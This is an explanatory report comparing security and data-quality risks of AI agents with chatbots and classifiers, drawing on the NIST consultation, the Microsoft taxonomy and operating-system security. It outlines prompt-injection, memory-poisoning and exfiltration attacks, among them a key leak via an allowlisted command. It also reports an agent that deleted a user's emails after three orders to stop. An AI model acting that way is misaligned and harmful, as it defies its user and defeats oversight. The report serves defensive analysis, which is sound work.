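# How security and data-quality problems differ between AI agents and non-agentic AI systems

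## Chatbots, agents and the problems being compared

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, such as an email account, a database or a program that runs code, with little human direction at each step. A non-agentic system returns an output, such as an answer or a classification, and leaves any action to a person or to fixed software. A spam filter is non-agentic, and so is a chatbot that only answers questions. An agent given the request "fix this bug" might search the code, edit files and rerun the tests until they pass. Chatbots and agents often run on the same large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to produce text. They differ mostly in the software around the model, which developers call scaffolding, and in the permissions granted to that software.

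Governments have begun to treat the security of agents as a separate subject. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a consultation with its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which covers systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves and excludes chatbots that aren't built to act autonomously. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents widely agreed that agents bring novel threats. They also widely agreed that the fundamental principles of cybersecurity still apply to agents, though those principles need adapting.

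### The agent loop

A woman returning from leave might open an email thread with forty replies and ask a model for a summary. Software copies the thread and her request into the model's context, which is all the text the model reads before its next output. The model writes a paragraph, and the process ends. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* describes a free feature of this kind, which condenses a long email conversation into its key points. If the summary gets a meeting date wrong, the original thread is still there below it and her calendar is unchanged.

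Now she gives the same model a goal: clear out the newsletters and answer anything about scheduling. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out how such a task runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Carried over to email, the sequence goes like this:

1. The software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's goal.
2. The model forms a plan and produces either a final message or a tool call, a structured request that the surrounding software carries out. The first call might be a search for every message that contains the word "unsubscribe".
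3. The software runs the search and appends the result, a few hundred subject lines, to the prompt.
4. The software sends the longer prompt back to the model, which reads the result and produces the next call: archive these 212 messages.
5. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call in it, such as a note that it has archived 212 newsletters and replied to three people about meetings. Control then returns to the user.

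Only that last message looks like a chatbot's answer. The main output is the changed mailbox, just as the main output of Codex is often the code it has written or edited.

Two details of Bolin's account matter for security. Codex resends the whole conversation with every query, so a sentence from an email the agent opened early on stays in the context for each later step. The context also has a maximum size, which an agent could exhaust by making hundreds of tool calls in one turn. When the text grows past a threshold, a process called compaction replaces it with a shorter version meant to preserve what has happened so far.

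*Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) describes the loop as a control system. At step t the world is in a state Sₜ (the whole mailbox), and the agent receives only a partial observation of it, Oₜ = Φ(Sₜ) (the search results). The agent's memory then becomes Mₜ = μ(Mₜ₋₁, Oₜ, Zₜ₋₁, Eₜ₋₁), where Zₜ₋₁ is the previous plan and Eₜ₋₁ is the feedback from the previous action. The model generates a new plan Zₜ from Mₜ and Oₜ, and an action Aₜ from Zₜ and Mₜ. The action changes the state of the world to Sₜ₊₁ = Env(Sₜ, Aₜ), so if the inbox agent archives the wrong messages, its next search runs on a mailbox that contains the mistake. The summariser also has an observation and an output, but its output doesn't change the state of the world, so an error in it cannot alter what the summariser reads next.

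### Where a person stops checking

A person who reads a chatbot's summary takes every action herself, so she has a chance to catch an error before it has any effect. Current products keep this check to different degrees. *New ways to create and get things done in Google Workspace* (Kim, 2026) describes an AI Inbox that drafts replies for the user to review, so a person can still check each email before it is sent. It also announces Gemini Spark, an agent that Google designed to ask the user before taking "high-stakes" actions such as sending emails or adding calendar events. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* includes archiving newsletters and unsubscribing from mailing lists among its example tasks, and tells users to monitor a task regularly. Someone has to decide which actions count as high-stakes, and that decision determines which ones the agent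 is meant to check with the user first.

Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, lost many emails in February 2026 when such a check failed. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported that Yue had tried the agent OpenClaw on a test inbox for weeks before connecting it to her real one. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her approval before acting. It deleted messages anyway, continued after three orders to stop, and halted only after she ran to the computer. Goldman reported that it deleted the entire inbox, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails. In a post reproduced by the blogger Simon Willison, Yue wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and "it lost my original instruction". This is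 one user's diagnosis of one incident, but it fits how the loop works, because a rule that exists only as text in the context disappears if the shortened version of the context leaves it out.

People also give up checking by choice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This is a reasonable way to supervise code, because a programmer can usually undo an edit, but it works less well for email, because the message may be sent before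 anyone interrupts.

The same study estimated from nearly a million tool calls that 73% had a human in the loop in some way and that only 0.8% were irreversible. Claude classified the calls, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the underlying data by hand. The figures are therefore rough, and they cover only one company's customers in late 2025 and early 2026. A rate of 0.8% means that one call in 125 cannot be undone, which adds up over a long run. Humans were involved in 67% of calls on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

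### Four properties that vary by degree

The summariser and the inbox manager differ in four properties, and each can change without the others.

A system's authority to act is the set of changes it can make without a person making them. A spam filter also leads to unsupervised action, since mail software moves whatever the filter flags, but a programmer chose that one action in advance. An agent chooses from a range of actions, and NIST's definition accordingly refers to tools for "discretionary actions".

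Exposure to outside content is how much the system reads that neither its user nor its developer wrote. Strangers write most of the emails in an inbox, and any of them can plant instructions there for the model to follow, an attack called indirect prompt injection. The summariser reads the same emails as the agent, but the possible consequences differ. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that an injection against a chat system may yield misleading text, while one against an agent with tools can cause unauthorised code to run or data to leak.

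Memory is information that the system stores and reads again in later steps or sessions. It lets an agent keep track of a long job, but it can also preserve a false statement.

Unsupervised steps are those a system runs between human checks. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer interviewed by Goldman, said that a system with 95% accuracy on single steps "becomes chaotic" over twenty. If each step failed independently and no failure could be repaired, the chance of getting all twenty steps right would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. This calculation does not account for real agents' ability to often detect a failed step and retry it.

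| System | Authority to act | Exposure to outside content | Memory | Unsupervised steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier, such as a spam filter | None of its own; fixed software acts on the label | The item it classifies | None between items | One |
| Plain chatbot | None | Whatever the user pastes in | The current conversation | One reply |
| Chatbot with search | Sends search queries | Web pages | The conversation, often with stored facts about the user | A few searches per reply |
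| Coding agent | Edits files and runs commands | Code, documentation, web pages, tool results | The task so far, plus notes and files it reads again later | From a handful to hundreds |
| Team of agents | The combined permissions of its members | All of the above, plus messages from other agents | Each member's own, plus any shared store | Potentially hundreds, some in parallel |

The middle row of the table describes what most people now mean by a chatbot. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) reported in March that Claude would recall earlier conversations for free users too, as ChatGPT already did. ChatGPT can also use stored memories when it turns a request into a web search. patmcguinness's *AI Memory Features for Personalization* repeats OpenAI's example of a vegan in San Francisco whose query for nearby restaurants becomes one for vegan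 restaurants in that city. The stored fact shapes the outgoing request, and pages written by strangers then enter the context. This is a short agent loop, though its only action is to look something up. Still, Arunkumar and colleagues are right that chat models in their basic form work turn by turn and keep no robust record of a task or its permissions over a long job.

Definitions that draw a sharp line between agents and non-agentic systems therefore fit some systems poorly. In *Agentic AI vs Non-Agentic AI*, Gupta, Arief and de Lemos define non-agentic systems as stateless, meaning that each interaction starts afresh, so their comparison of risks treats memory poisoning as inapplicable to such systems. A chatbot that remembers its users falls outside this definition, even though it isn't much of an agent.

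Their rubric for degrees of agency is more useful. It has three levels, from basic to fully autonomous, on six dimensions: autonomy, goal orientation, reasoning and planning, tool use, memory, and safety guardrails. In their flight-booking example, a system at the low end finds flights, and a person enters the details and pays. A system at the high end reads the calendar, picks a flight, pays with a virtual card, records the booking, and tries another flight if the first has sold out. In another example, regulations change for a bank. A non-agentic system only summarises the change for a compliance officer and lists the affected customers. An agent detects the change by itself and starts rechecking those customers' identities.

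A single product can sit at different levels of the rubric at once. A chatbot that remembers its users across sessions but has no tools gets the top grade for memory and the bottom grade for tool use. The guardrails dimension fits less well with the rest because it describes how well an agent is protected. At its highest level, the system detects safety and privacy problems and stops for review. A highly autonomous agent can be poorly protected, and security people worry about that case most.

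*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) likewise builds profiles of systems instead of sorting them into two categories. It describes agency along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (the ability to affect the environment directly), goal complexity and generality. It applies them to systems as different as a Waymo car and ChatGPT 3.5. Autonomy and efficacy correspond roughly to unsupervised steps and authority to act. The four dimensions don't include exposure or memory, but a security comparison needs both because they determine how hostile or faulty text enters a system and how long it stays there.

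### The four problem areas and the non-agentic baseline

Cybersecurity means keeping secrets secret (confidentiality), preventing unauthorised changes to data and systems (integrity), and keeping both usable when people need them (availability). The threat is usually an attacker, but NIST also includes cases where a model that nobody has tampered with endangers confidentiality, integrity or availability by its own behaviour. Yue's deleted emails are an example.

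Data quality is how well data suit their intended use. People judge it by accuracy, completeness, consistency, timeliness and known origin. Provenance is the record of where data came from and what has changed them. If an address book still contains a former colleague's details, that is a data-quality problem even if no one meant any harm. It becomes a security problem when an agent sends that person a contract.

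Trustworthiness is whether people have good grounds to rely on a system. Qi and colleagues stress that it has several dimensions that can conflict, as when a larger memory makes an agent more effective but puts more private information at risk. They argue that evaluators should judge an agent by the steps it took as well as by its result. If an agent opens confidential files while tidying an inbox, an evaluator who checks only the final inbox will miss that failure.

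Governance covers the rules, permissions and records that determine who may authorise a system, who supervises it and who is responsible for any damage it causes. Responsibility is fairly clear with a summariser, because a person reads the text and acts on it.

Non-agentic systems have many problems of their own, and any claim about agents has to be compared against them. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), NIST groups attacks on predictive systems into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, and adds misuse for generative systems. Evasion relies on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model give the wrong output, such as a spam message reworded to pass the filter. In training-data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data the model learns from. Privacy attacks can reveal whether a particular person's record was in the training data (membership inference) or reconstruct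 sensitive data from the model's outputs (model inversion). Gupta and colleagues add model extraction, in which an attacker sends enough queries to build a copy of a proprietary model. Chatbots introduced the jailbreak, a request worded to make the model do what its developers trained it to refuse. They also give false answers with no attacker involved. Gupta and colleagues think human procedures can often contain such threats because the system does not act by itself. That depends on someone checking the output, and a busy reader may accept a summary without reading the original.

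### Holding the model fixed

When a company compares its old support chatbot with a new inbox agent, the model, tools, data and permissions all differ. If the agent causes more incidents, the company can't tell from the comparison which difference was responsible. The newer model may also be better at refusing harmful requests, which could hide a danger that comes from the tools.

The cleaner method keeps the model and the request the same and changes one thing. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, gave models identical requests in a chatbot format and in an agent format, which adds a description of the agent's role, instructions for using tools, and the tools' specifications. They then added those parts one at a time. Because an agent's prompt is longer, and length alone might affect the model, they also padded some chatbot prompts with harmless text to about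 the same length. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) accounts for the fact that some models refuse more than others to begin with. Its main measure includes only the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, and counts how many of the matching runs with tools lead to an unsafe call.

A comparison can also vary the AI's autonomy. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a study of how people assign causal responsibility, varies autonomy between its scenarios and keeps efficacy, generality and goal complexity constant.

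In practice, these properties are hard to separate. A search tool gives a model a little authority, but it also brings in outside text, lengthens the context and adds steps, so an experiment "with and without tools" often changes several properties at once. Laboratory tasks also tend to be small. By Yue's account, her agent behaved well for weeks on a test inbox but deleted her mail in a larger one, and the difference was size. A comparison using only the test inbox would have missed the problem.

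## The case that agents bring new kinds of problem

An attack on a classifier or a chatbot targets its output, and the harm comes when somebody uses the result. An attacker can also target an agent's goal, its plan, its permissions and the notes it saves for later use. Gupta and colleagues at the University of Kent call these threats behaviour-centric and contrast them with the threats to data and models that earlier research studied. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) summarises a similar point from Boston Consulting Group's filing to NIST, which said that security now depends on what a system has permission to do rather than on what a model can generate.

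### Why the combination matters

Wallsten and Oh Lam reviewed the filings for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, and repeatedly found the argument that agents bring new problems because they combine unpredictable reasoning, delegated authority, lasting memory and many steps at machine speed. According to this argument, these features together produce failures that none of them would produce alone.

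The inbox agent might read an email on Monday from a stranger who says the accounts department has moved and invoices should now go to a new address. The agent saves this as a useful fact. On Thursday its user asks it to deal with the week's invoices, and it sends them to the stranger. Each step is something the user might want, since a good assistant reads the mail, remembers changes of address and forwards invoices when asked.

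The attack is much weaker if any one of these properties is missing. Without the authority to send email, the agent can only suggest the wrong address to a person. Without memory, the false address has to reach the agent in the same session as the invoices. If she approves every message, she may notice the unfamiliar recipient. An ordinary forwarding rule has authority and runs unsupervised, but a stranger's message can't make it use a new address. This last contrast is central to *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), a filing for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Traditional software carries out predefined instructions, whereas an agent interprets what it reads and selects its own actions, so an organisation has to trust the agent's judgement as well as its execution.

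Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find their weaknesses, has staged an attack similar to the invoice attack. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues) describes a test email assistant that stored an instruction from one email and later forwarded messages about internal code to an outsider.

Some failures don't involve an attacker. In one of the taxonomy's hypothetical cases, an agent assigned to add entries to a nearly full database deletes all the existing entries to make room. A chatbot might give equally bad advice, but the data would be lost only if a person followed it.

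The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), another think tank, told NIST that existing frameworks do not fully address the national security vulnerabilities that agents introduce. But FDD's *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) also concedes part of the opposing case, warning that adversaries can reuse attacks that already work on conventional AI, although these attacks now manipulate actions as well as outputs. That could be a new kind of problem or an existing one with more serious consequences.

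### Six risks, with and without agency

Gupta and colleagues compared AI agents with non-agentic AI systems. They searched three databases of academic papers, found 60 that seemed relevant, dropped 20 after reading the abstracts, and built a table of six risks from the other 40. The first three columns below condense their table. The last column shows whether their entries also apply to a chatbot with memory or search, which their table leaves out.

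| Risk | Non-agentic system | Agent | Chatbot with memory or search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised action, including prompt injection | Wrong output or classification | An attack alters long-term goals, decisions or plans | Wrong output, and possibly a misdirected search |
| Tool misuse and privilege escalation | Not applicable: it takes no autonomous action | An attack triggers unauthorised use of tools or outside services | Applies on a small scale, because search is a tool |
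| Memory poisoning | Not applicable: it is stateless | An attack has a lasting effect on reasoning, knowledge or preferences | Applies if the chatbot has memory |
| Goal manipulation or drift | Not possible: people set fixed goals | Behaviour gradually moves away from the intended goal | Applies within a conversation, and for longer with memory |
| Multi-agent vulnerabilities | Not affected: it produces a single output | Damage spreads across agents, tools and domains | Not affected while people carry text between systems |
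| Identity, authentication and lifecycle | It runs predefined logic and does not direct itself | It acts as a digital identity with delegated rights | Mostly not affected, unless it can log in to the user's accounts |

The entry on memory is the most clearly wrong, because chatbots that remember their users aren't stateless. Bryan and colleagues list memory poisoning as a problem that already exists in other AI systems. The entry on tools is also partly wrong, since a search query that includes a stored fact about the user sends that fact to an outside service.

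The Kent team's rubric undermines the two-column layout. Under the rubric, a system that can search counts as moderately agentic in tool use, and one with short-term memory counts as moderately agentic in memory, so many of today's chatbots fall between the columns. Hayum and colleagues make a similar comparison in five rows (autonomy, oversight, input channels, memory and contact with other agents) and discuss borderline cases in footnotes. They write that a chatbot that searches "potentially crosses the boundary between chatbots and agents", and they say the same of one connected to memory or to other chatbots.

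The rows on multiple agents and identity are more convincing, as is most of the row on tools, but mainly because they are true by definition. If a non-agentic system is one that takes no actions, it can't misuse a tool. Gupta and colleagues ran no experiments, and they report that methods for evaluating the security of agents are largely absent, which makes comparison difficult. Their table is a good list of places to look for new problems, but it can't show how often those problems occur or whether a chatbot on the same model would have failed in an equally harmful way.

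### How Microsoft sorts new failures from old ones

Bryan and colleagues (April 2025) classified each agent failure by whether it had been seen in other AI systems. They drew on tests of Microsoft's own agents, reviews by teams across the company and interviews with outside developers. A "novel" failure is unique to agentic AI and has not appeared in non-agentic generative systems. An "existing" failure has appeared in other AI systems but, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), matters more in agents because it is more likely or does more damage there.

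They found 10 novel failures and 17 existing ones. Six of the novel failures concern security:

- An attacker takes over an agent by changing its instructions or its model.
- An attacker adds a malicious agent to a team.
- A malicious agent impersonates a legitimate one.
- An attacker corrupts the process that creates new agents.
- An attacker disrupts the order in which agents do their work.
- Several agents together assemble a jailbreak that none of them received whole, so filters looking for known jailbreaks miss it.

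According to the taxonomy, all six novel security failures are likely in systems with several agents, and it lists none for an agent working alone. The other four novel failures concern safety. One of these also requires several agents, which may send each other harmful text that a user then reads in the logs. The other three can occur with a single agent. It may favour some users over others when balancing their needs, it may put its goal ahead of people's safety, and an organisation that hands work over to it may forget how to do that work.

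The taxonomy classifies indirect prompt injection and the bypassing of human approval as existing failures, even though Bryan and colleagues call indirect prompt injection potentially the most significant failure for agents. Some of the other classifications are debatable. "Excessive agency" counts as existing, but the example is an agent that dismisses an employee when a manager had only asked for advice, which a plain chatbot could not do. The totals are also a poor measure of the balance between new and old failures, because the taxonomy leaves out inherited failures unless agents add something to them.

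Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven categories based on a year of testing. Its clearest claim of novelty is for attacks on the agent's supply chain. Agents read plain-language descriptions of tools from registries that other people run, so an attacker who plants an instruction in a description can change what the agent does without altering any code. Another new category covers visual attacks on agents that operate a computer through its screen, for example with text too small for a person to notice. A third covers agents that reveal how they work. This is more serious than a chatbot leaking its standing instructions, which mostly embarrasses its owner, because an agent that lists its tools and explains what triggers a request for approval helps an attacker plan an attack.

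In another of the seven, one agent gives another false information about its permissions. Microsoft compares this to the confused deputy, an old software problem in which a program is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. The remaining three are the quiet redirection of an agent's goal, the abuse of protocols that connect agents to tools, and early inputs that bias later steps in a session.

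The red team's results support the combination argument better than they support the list of novel failures. The team bypassed human approval more consistently than it exploited any other weakness, and its prompt injection and memory poisoning attacks often succeeded. The 2025 taxonomy had classed all three as existing failures. The results of chaining steps together were more unusual. In some tests, no single step clearly called for review, although the overall result did. In others, an outside input led to stolen data or access to further systems, with no human involvement after the agent started. Microsoft describes these frequencies with terms such as "very high" and gives no counts. It also has a commercial interest in the findings, because it has products to protect and sells security software. Still, its evidence comes from attacking deployed systems, which a literature review does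 not do.

### What the US consultation asked and heard

In a January 2026 request, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked about three kinds of "novel risks", setting aside flaws that agents share with other software, such as weak authentication. The first is that hostile data can mislead a model during training or use. The second is that someone may have planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. The third is that an uncompromised model may still do harm by meeting its goal as literally stated in a way that defeats the purpose.

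All three can affect a chatbot too. A backdoor, for example, stays in the model whatever software surrounds it. The request mostly compared agents with traditional software, including in its opening question about which threats were "unique". Only its question about patching and updating compared agents with non-agentic AI. NIST's announcement of the request, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, is more relevant to that second comparison because it attributes the distinct risks to combining a model's outputs with the functions of software.

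Many of the answers mix comparisons with traditional software and comparisons with non-agentic AI. Hayum and colleagues, for example, list four ways agents differ from traditional software: developers can't fully specify an agent's behaviour, trace a failure to a line of code, easily tell whether an attacker has compromised it, or confirm that a patch has worked. All four points are equally true of a chatbot on the same model, so only the paper's separate comparison with chatbots is relevant to how agents differ from other AI systems.

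More than 930 organisations and individuals replied, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. Wallsten and Oh Lam counted over 80 substantive comments. BSA, a trade group for software companies, named four threats as unique to agents: actions in the real world that need oversight, switching between tools in ways that fixed policies can't cover, retained information that attackers can poison, and unpredictable behaviour that defeats rule-based controls. It proposed keeping track of every agent, cataloguing its permissions, verifying the origin of its code and monitoring it in real time, but none of these remedies is specific to agents.

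In NIST's summary, published as AI 800-5, Riggs and colleagues recorded wide agreement that agents bring new kinds of problem. Requests to keep the existing rules were equally common. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that the most common position, taken by Amazon, Microsoft and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was to extend current NIST frameworks rather than build a separate regime. This position is compatible with agreement that the problems are new, since a new threat may only need an existing control with different settings.

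These positions also suit many of the people who hold them. Extending voluntary guidance spares companies new rules, and describing a threat as new helps them sell products. Okta, which sells identity management, wants agents to have "first-class digital identities". GoDaddy, which sells domain names, proposed a naming service for agents that relies on domains. Elastic, which sells security monitoring, proposed an "Agentic SOC", a security operations centre that would learn how agents normally behave and isolate suspicious ones.

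Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that any one firm could dictate the outcome, because the filers work on many different parts of the technology. They worry more that whichever design NIST picks will become the default and give its owner a lasting advantage. Commercial interest can't fully explain why filers described agents as a distinct problem, since two think tanks with no security products to sell did the same. But the filers were asked for unique threats and were therefore likely to name some, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the threats are new.

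In November 2026, NIST (2026) opened a draft of its latest *Adversarial Machine Learning* taxonomy for comment. The draft extends NIST's earlier work, focuses on attacks on agentic systems, and adds a separate index of these attacks.

### What would count as new

If "new" means new to software engineers, chatbots had already introduced many of the new problems. If it means absent from chatbots, tool misuse qualifies almost automatically. A stricter, testable standard is a failure that no existing control prevents, even when engineers apply the control properly. The invoice attack doesn't meet this standard, because software that lets the agent send invoices only to approved addresses would stop the theft, and companies kept lists of approved payees long before they had agents.

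A harder case is an agent that does damage using permissions it legitimately holds, with no attacker involved. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that federal definitions of a security incident don't fit this case. The statutory definition refers to harm done "without lawful authority", and such an agent had authority. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) addressed the gap in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It covers "super intelligence agents", which it defines much as NIST had defined AI agents in January. It introduces the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach limits its operator has set. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system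 or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. Actions that result from prompt injection count as instructed, because an attacker gave the instruction.

Most of the remedies for this new category of problem already exist. Nine of the document's ten technical controls cite existing NIST guidance, starting with the rule that an agent gets only the access its task needs. The remaining control is to give the agent clear instructions about the scope and limits of its task. NIST, NSA and CISA still hold that agents' unpredictability and ability to act raise considerations beyond established practice, and they tell operators to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently.

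Citing an existing control doesn't prove that it works on an agent. One probably would have worked in Yue's case, since software that blocked each deletion until she confirmed it would have saved her mail. The attack chains that Microsoft's red team built are a better candidate for a new kind of problem, because a person who approves steps one at a time may see no reason to refuse any of them. Microsoft concluded that detecting these chains requires analysing behaviour across the whole session, which most of the systems it tested could not do. A fair test would add that analysis and the other established controls to an agent, let attackers spread their work over many harmless-looking steps, and count the chains that still succeed.

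## The case that agents bring familiar problems with higher stakes

People who see agents as a familiar problem want engineers to treat the model the way operating systems already treat the untrusted programs they routinely run. A game from an unknown developer may be faulty or malicious, so the operating system confines it to its own area of memory and checks each attempt to open a file. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, sets out this view in detail, treating the model as an untrusted component and putting the security rules in the software around it.

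The standard design has a reference monitor, which checks each request from the untrusted program against a written policy and permits or rejects it. The monitor, the policy and the software they depend on make up the trusted computing base, which has to work correctly for the whole system to be secure. In the inbox agent, the model could produce any tool call, but the monitor would let through only the emails that the policy allows. It would block a forbidden call whether the call came from a hidden instruction, an ordinary mistake or a badly trained goal. This directly counters Hayum and colleagues' argument that an organisation has to trust an agent's judgement.

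Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, compare agents to operating systems part by part. The model corresponds to a computer user, who may fall for a phishing email. The software that runs the agent corresponds to the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls access to everything else. Tools correspond to the requests that programs make to the kernel, and the context to working memory. They see no need for a new framework to deal with agents' unpredictability or their contact with untrusted parties, because operating-system researchers have worked on both problems for decades.

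### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

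The code that wrote the output had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. Hardy traced the failure to the compiler's use of two permissions, the company's for writing statistics and the customer's for writing debugging output. The compiler had no way to specify to the operating system which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the permission to use it. With capabilities, a customer who lacked one for the billing file could not have directed the compiler's debugging output there.

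The inbox agent is in the same position as the compiler. Its user has let it read and send her mail. In the invoice attack, a stranger without that permission supplies the new address, much as the customer named the billing file. The mail server accepts the agent's message because it comes from an account that is allowed to send it. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) draws the same parallel and includes unauthorised emails among the possible results. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) also describes the agent as a deputy that uses its user's privileges.

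The parallel with the confused deputy is imperfect. *Silent Egress* (2026) points out that the traditional problem is uncertainty about which party the deputy is serving, whereas an agent's problem is uncertainty about what its user intended. An agent that finds a forwarding request in an email has to work out whether its user would want it to comply. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which a confused-deputy attack requires that the agent is permitted to access a resource and the user isn't. An employee who gets everyone's salaries by asking an agent with access to the personnel database fits this definition. The invoice theft doesn't, because the user could have forwarded the invoices herself.

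Developers are still building confused deputies in Hardy's broader sense. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of three popular agent toolkits: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's payments toolkit. By default, all three limit which tools the model can call, but none checks the values in each call against a policy. In a test with a simulated shop, LangChain's standard code changed the account that received the shop's money to an attacker's account. A simple check against the shop's list of accounts blocked the same call. Mellafe Zuvic scripted the model's output, so the test shows what the toolkit does with a bad call but does not measure how often models produce one.

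### Older injection attacks

SQL injection is an attack on websites that insert whatever a visitor types into a database command, for example to look up a customer. If the visitor types a piece of SQL, the language of such commands, the database may run it. The attack has existed for nearly 30 years, and parameterised queries reliably prevent it. With these, the website sends the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database can never interpret the text as a command.

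Computer memory has a similar weakness because it holds both programs and data. In a buffer overflow attack, an attacker sends a program more data than it has room for, and the processor may run the excess as code. Operating systems counter this by marking regions of memory as either writable or executable, but not both, so the processor won't run incoming data. Attackers can still reuse code already in executable memory, but the rule remains a basic part of operating-system security.

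Indirect prompt injection looks like the same mistake. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, describes a recruiter's tool that uses an LLM to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text instructing the model to approve the CV, and it does. The example supports the case that the problem is familiar, because the tool only returns a score. The weakness affects any LLM that processes strangers' text, whether or not it can act.

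However, the old remedy doesn't work for LLMs. A database can handle commands and values differently, but an LLM receives both in a single stream of tokens (words or pieces of words). It has no equivalent of a parameter or a non-executable region. Pirch and colleagues call the problem "analogous but harder". Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, ask readers to imagine memory protection that works only some of the time. A monitor that refuses 99% of unauthorised requests still lets through 1%, which attackers can find and exploit.

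David C therefore recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and limiting the damage it can do. Under one suggested rule, when a model reads text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's level. While reading a stranger's email, the inbox agent would have no more right to forward invoices than the stranger does. David C fears a repeat of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites. These attacks became rare only after a decade of breaches led to better defaults.

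### Five principles and eleven attacks

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* bases its case on five principles:

- **Least privilege:** each component gets only the permissions its task needs.
- **Tamper resistance:** attackers cannot alter the trusted computing base.
- **Complete mediation:** the reference monitor checks every request, and no request can bypass it.
- **Secure information flow:** sensitive information cannot reach untrusted places, even by indirect routes.
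- **Human weak link:** the design allows for people who approve requests they don't understand, set the policy too loosely or write faulty code.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included least privilege and complete mediation in their 1975 list of security principles. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) builds on that list and describes its design as "unchanged principles" in a changed setting.

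A data leak in Claude Code shows how the principles apply. An attacker hides an instruction in a code file, and the agent reads it while working on something else. The agent follows the instruction and opens a file containing the developer's secret keys. It then runs a common command for testing a network connection, with a key included in the address. To find that address, the computer sends a lookup request over the internet, which delivers the key to a server the attacker controls. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but its developers had put this one on a list of safe commands.

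According to the position paper, letting the agent run the command with any address violated least privilege, and sending secrets to an unknown server violated secure information flow. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), in its entry *CVE-2025-55284 Detail*, attributes the flaw to "an overly broad allowlist of safe commands". The entry uses GitHub's classification of the flaw as operating-system command injection, a category that predates AI agents. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw. Removing a command from the allowlist is enough to restore the approval request, even if the model still follows hidden instructions.

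The paper sorts eleven real attacks this way. All eleven violated secure information flow, so the last column of the table below lists only the other principles.

| System attacked | Result | Other principles violated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Private data leaked through a link that the user clicked | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin, a coding agent (first attack) | The agent made its files accessible from the internet | Least privilege |
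| Devin (second attack) | The agent sent secret keys to an attacker | Least privilege |
| ChatGPT's memory | A saved instruction leaked later conversations | Tamper resistance |
| Amp, a coding agent | The agent changed its own settings and ran an attacker's commands | Tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek's chatbot | A script in the victim's browser stole a login token | Complete mediation |
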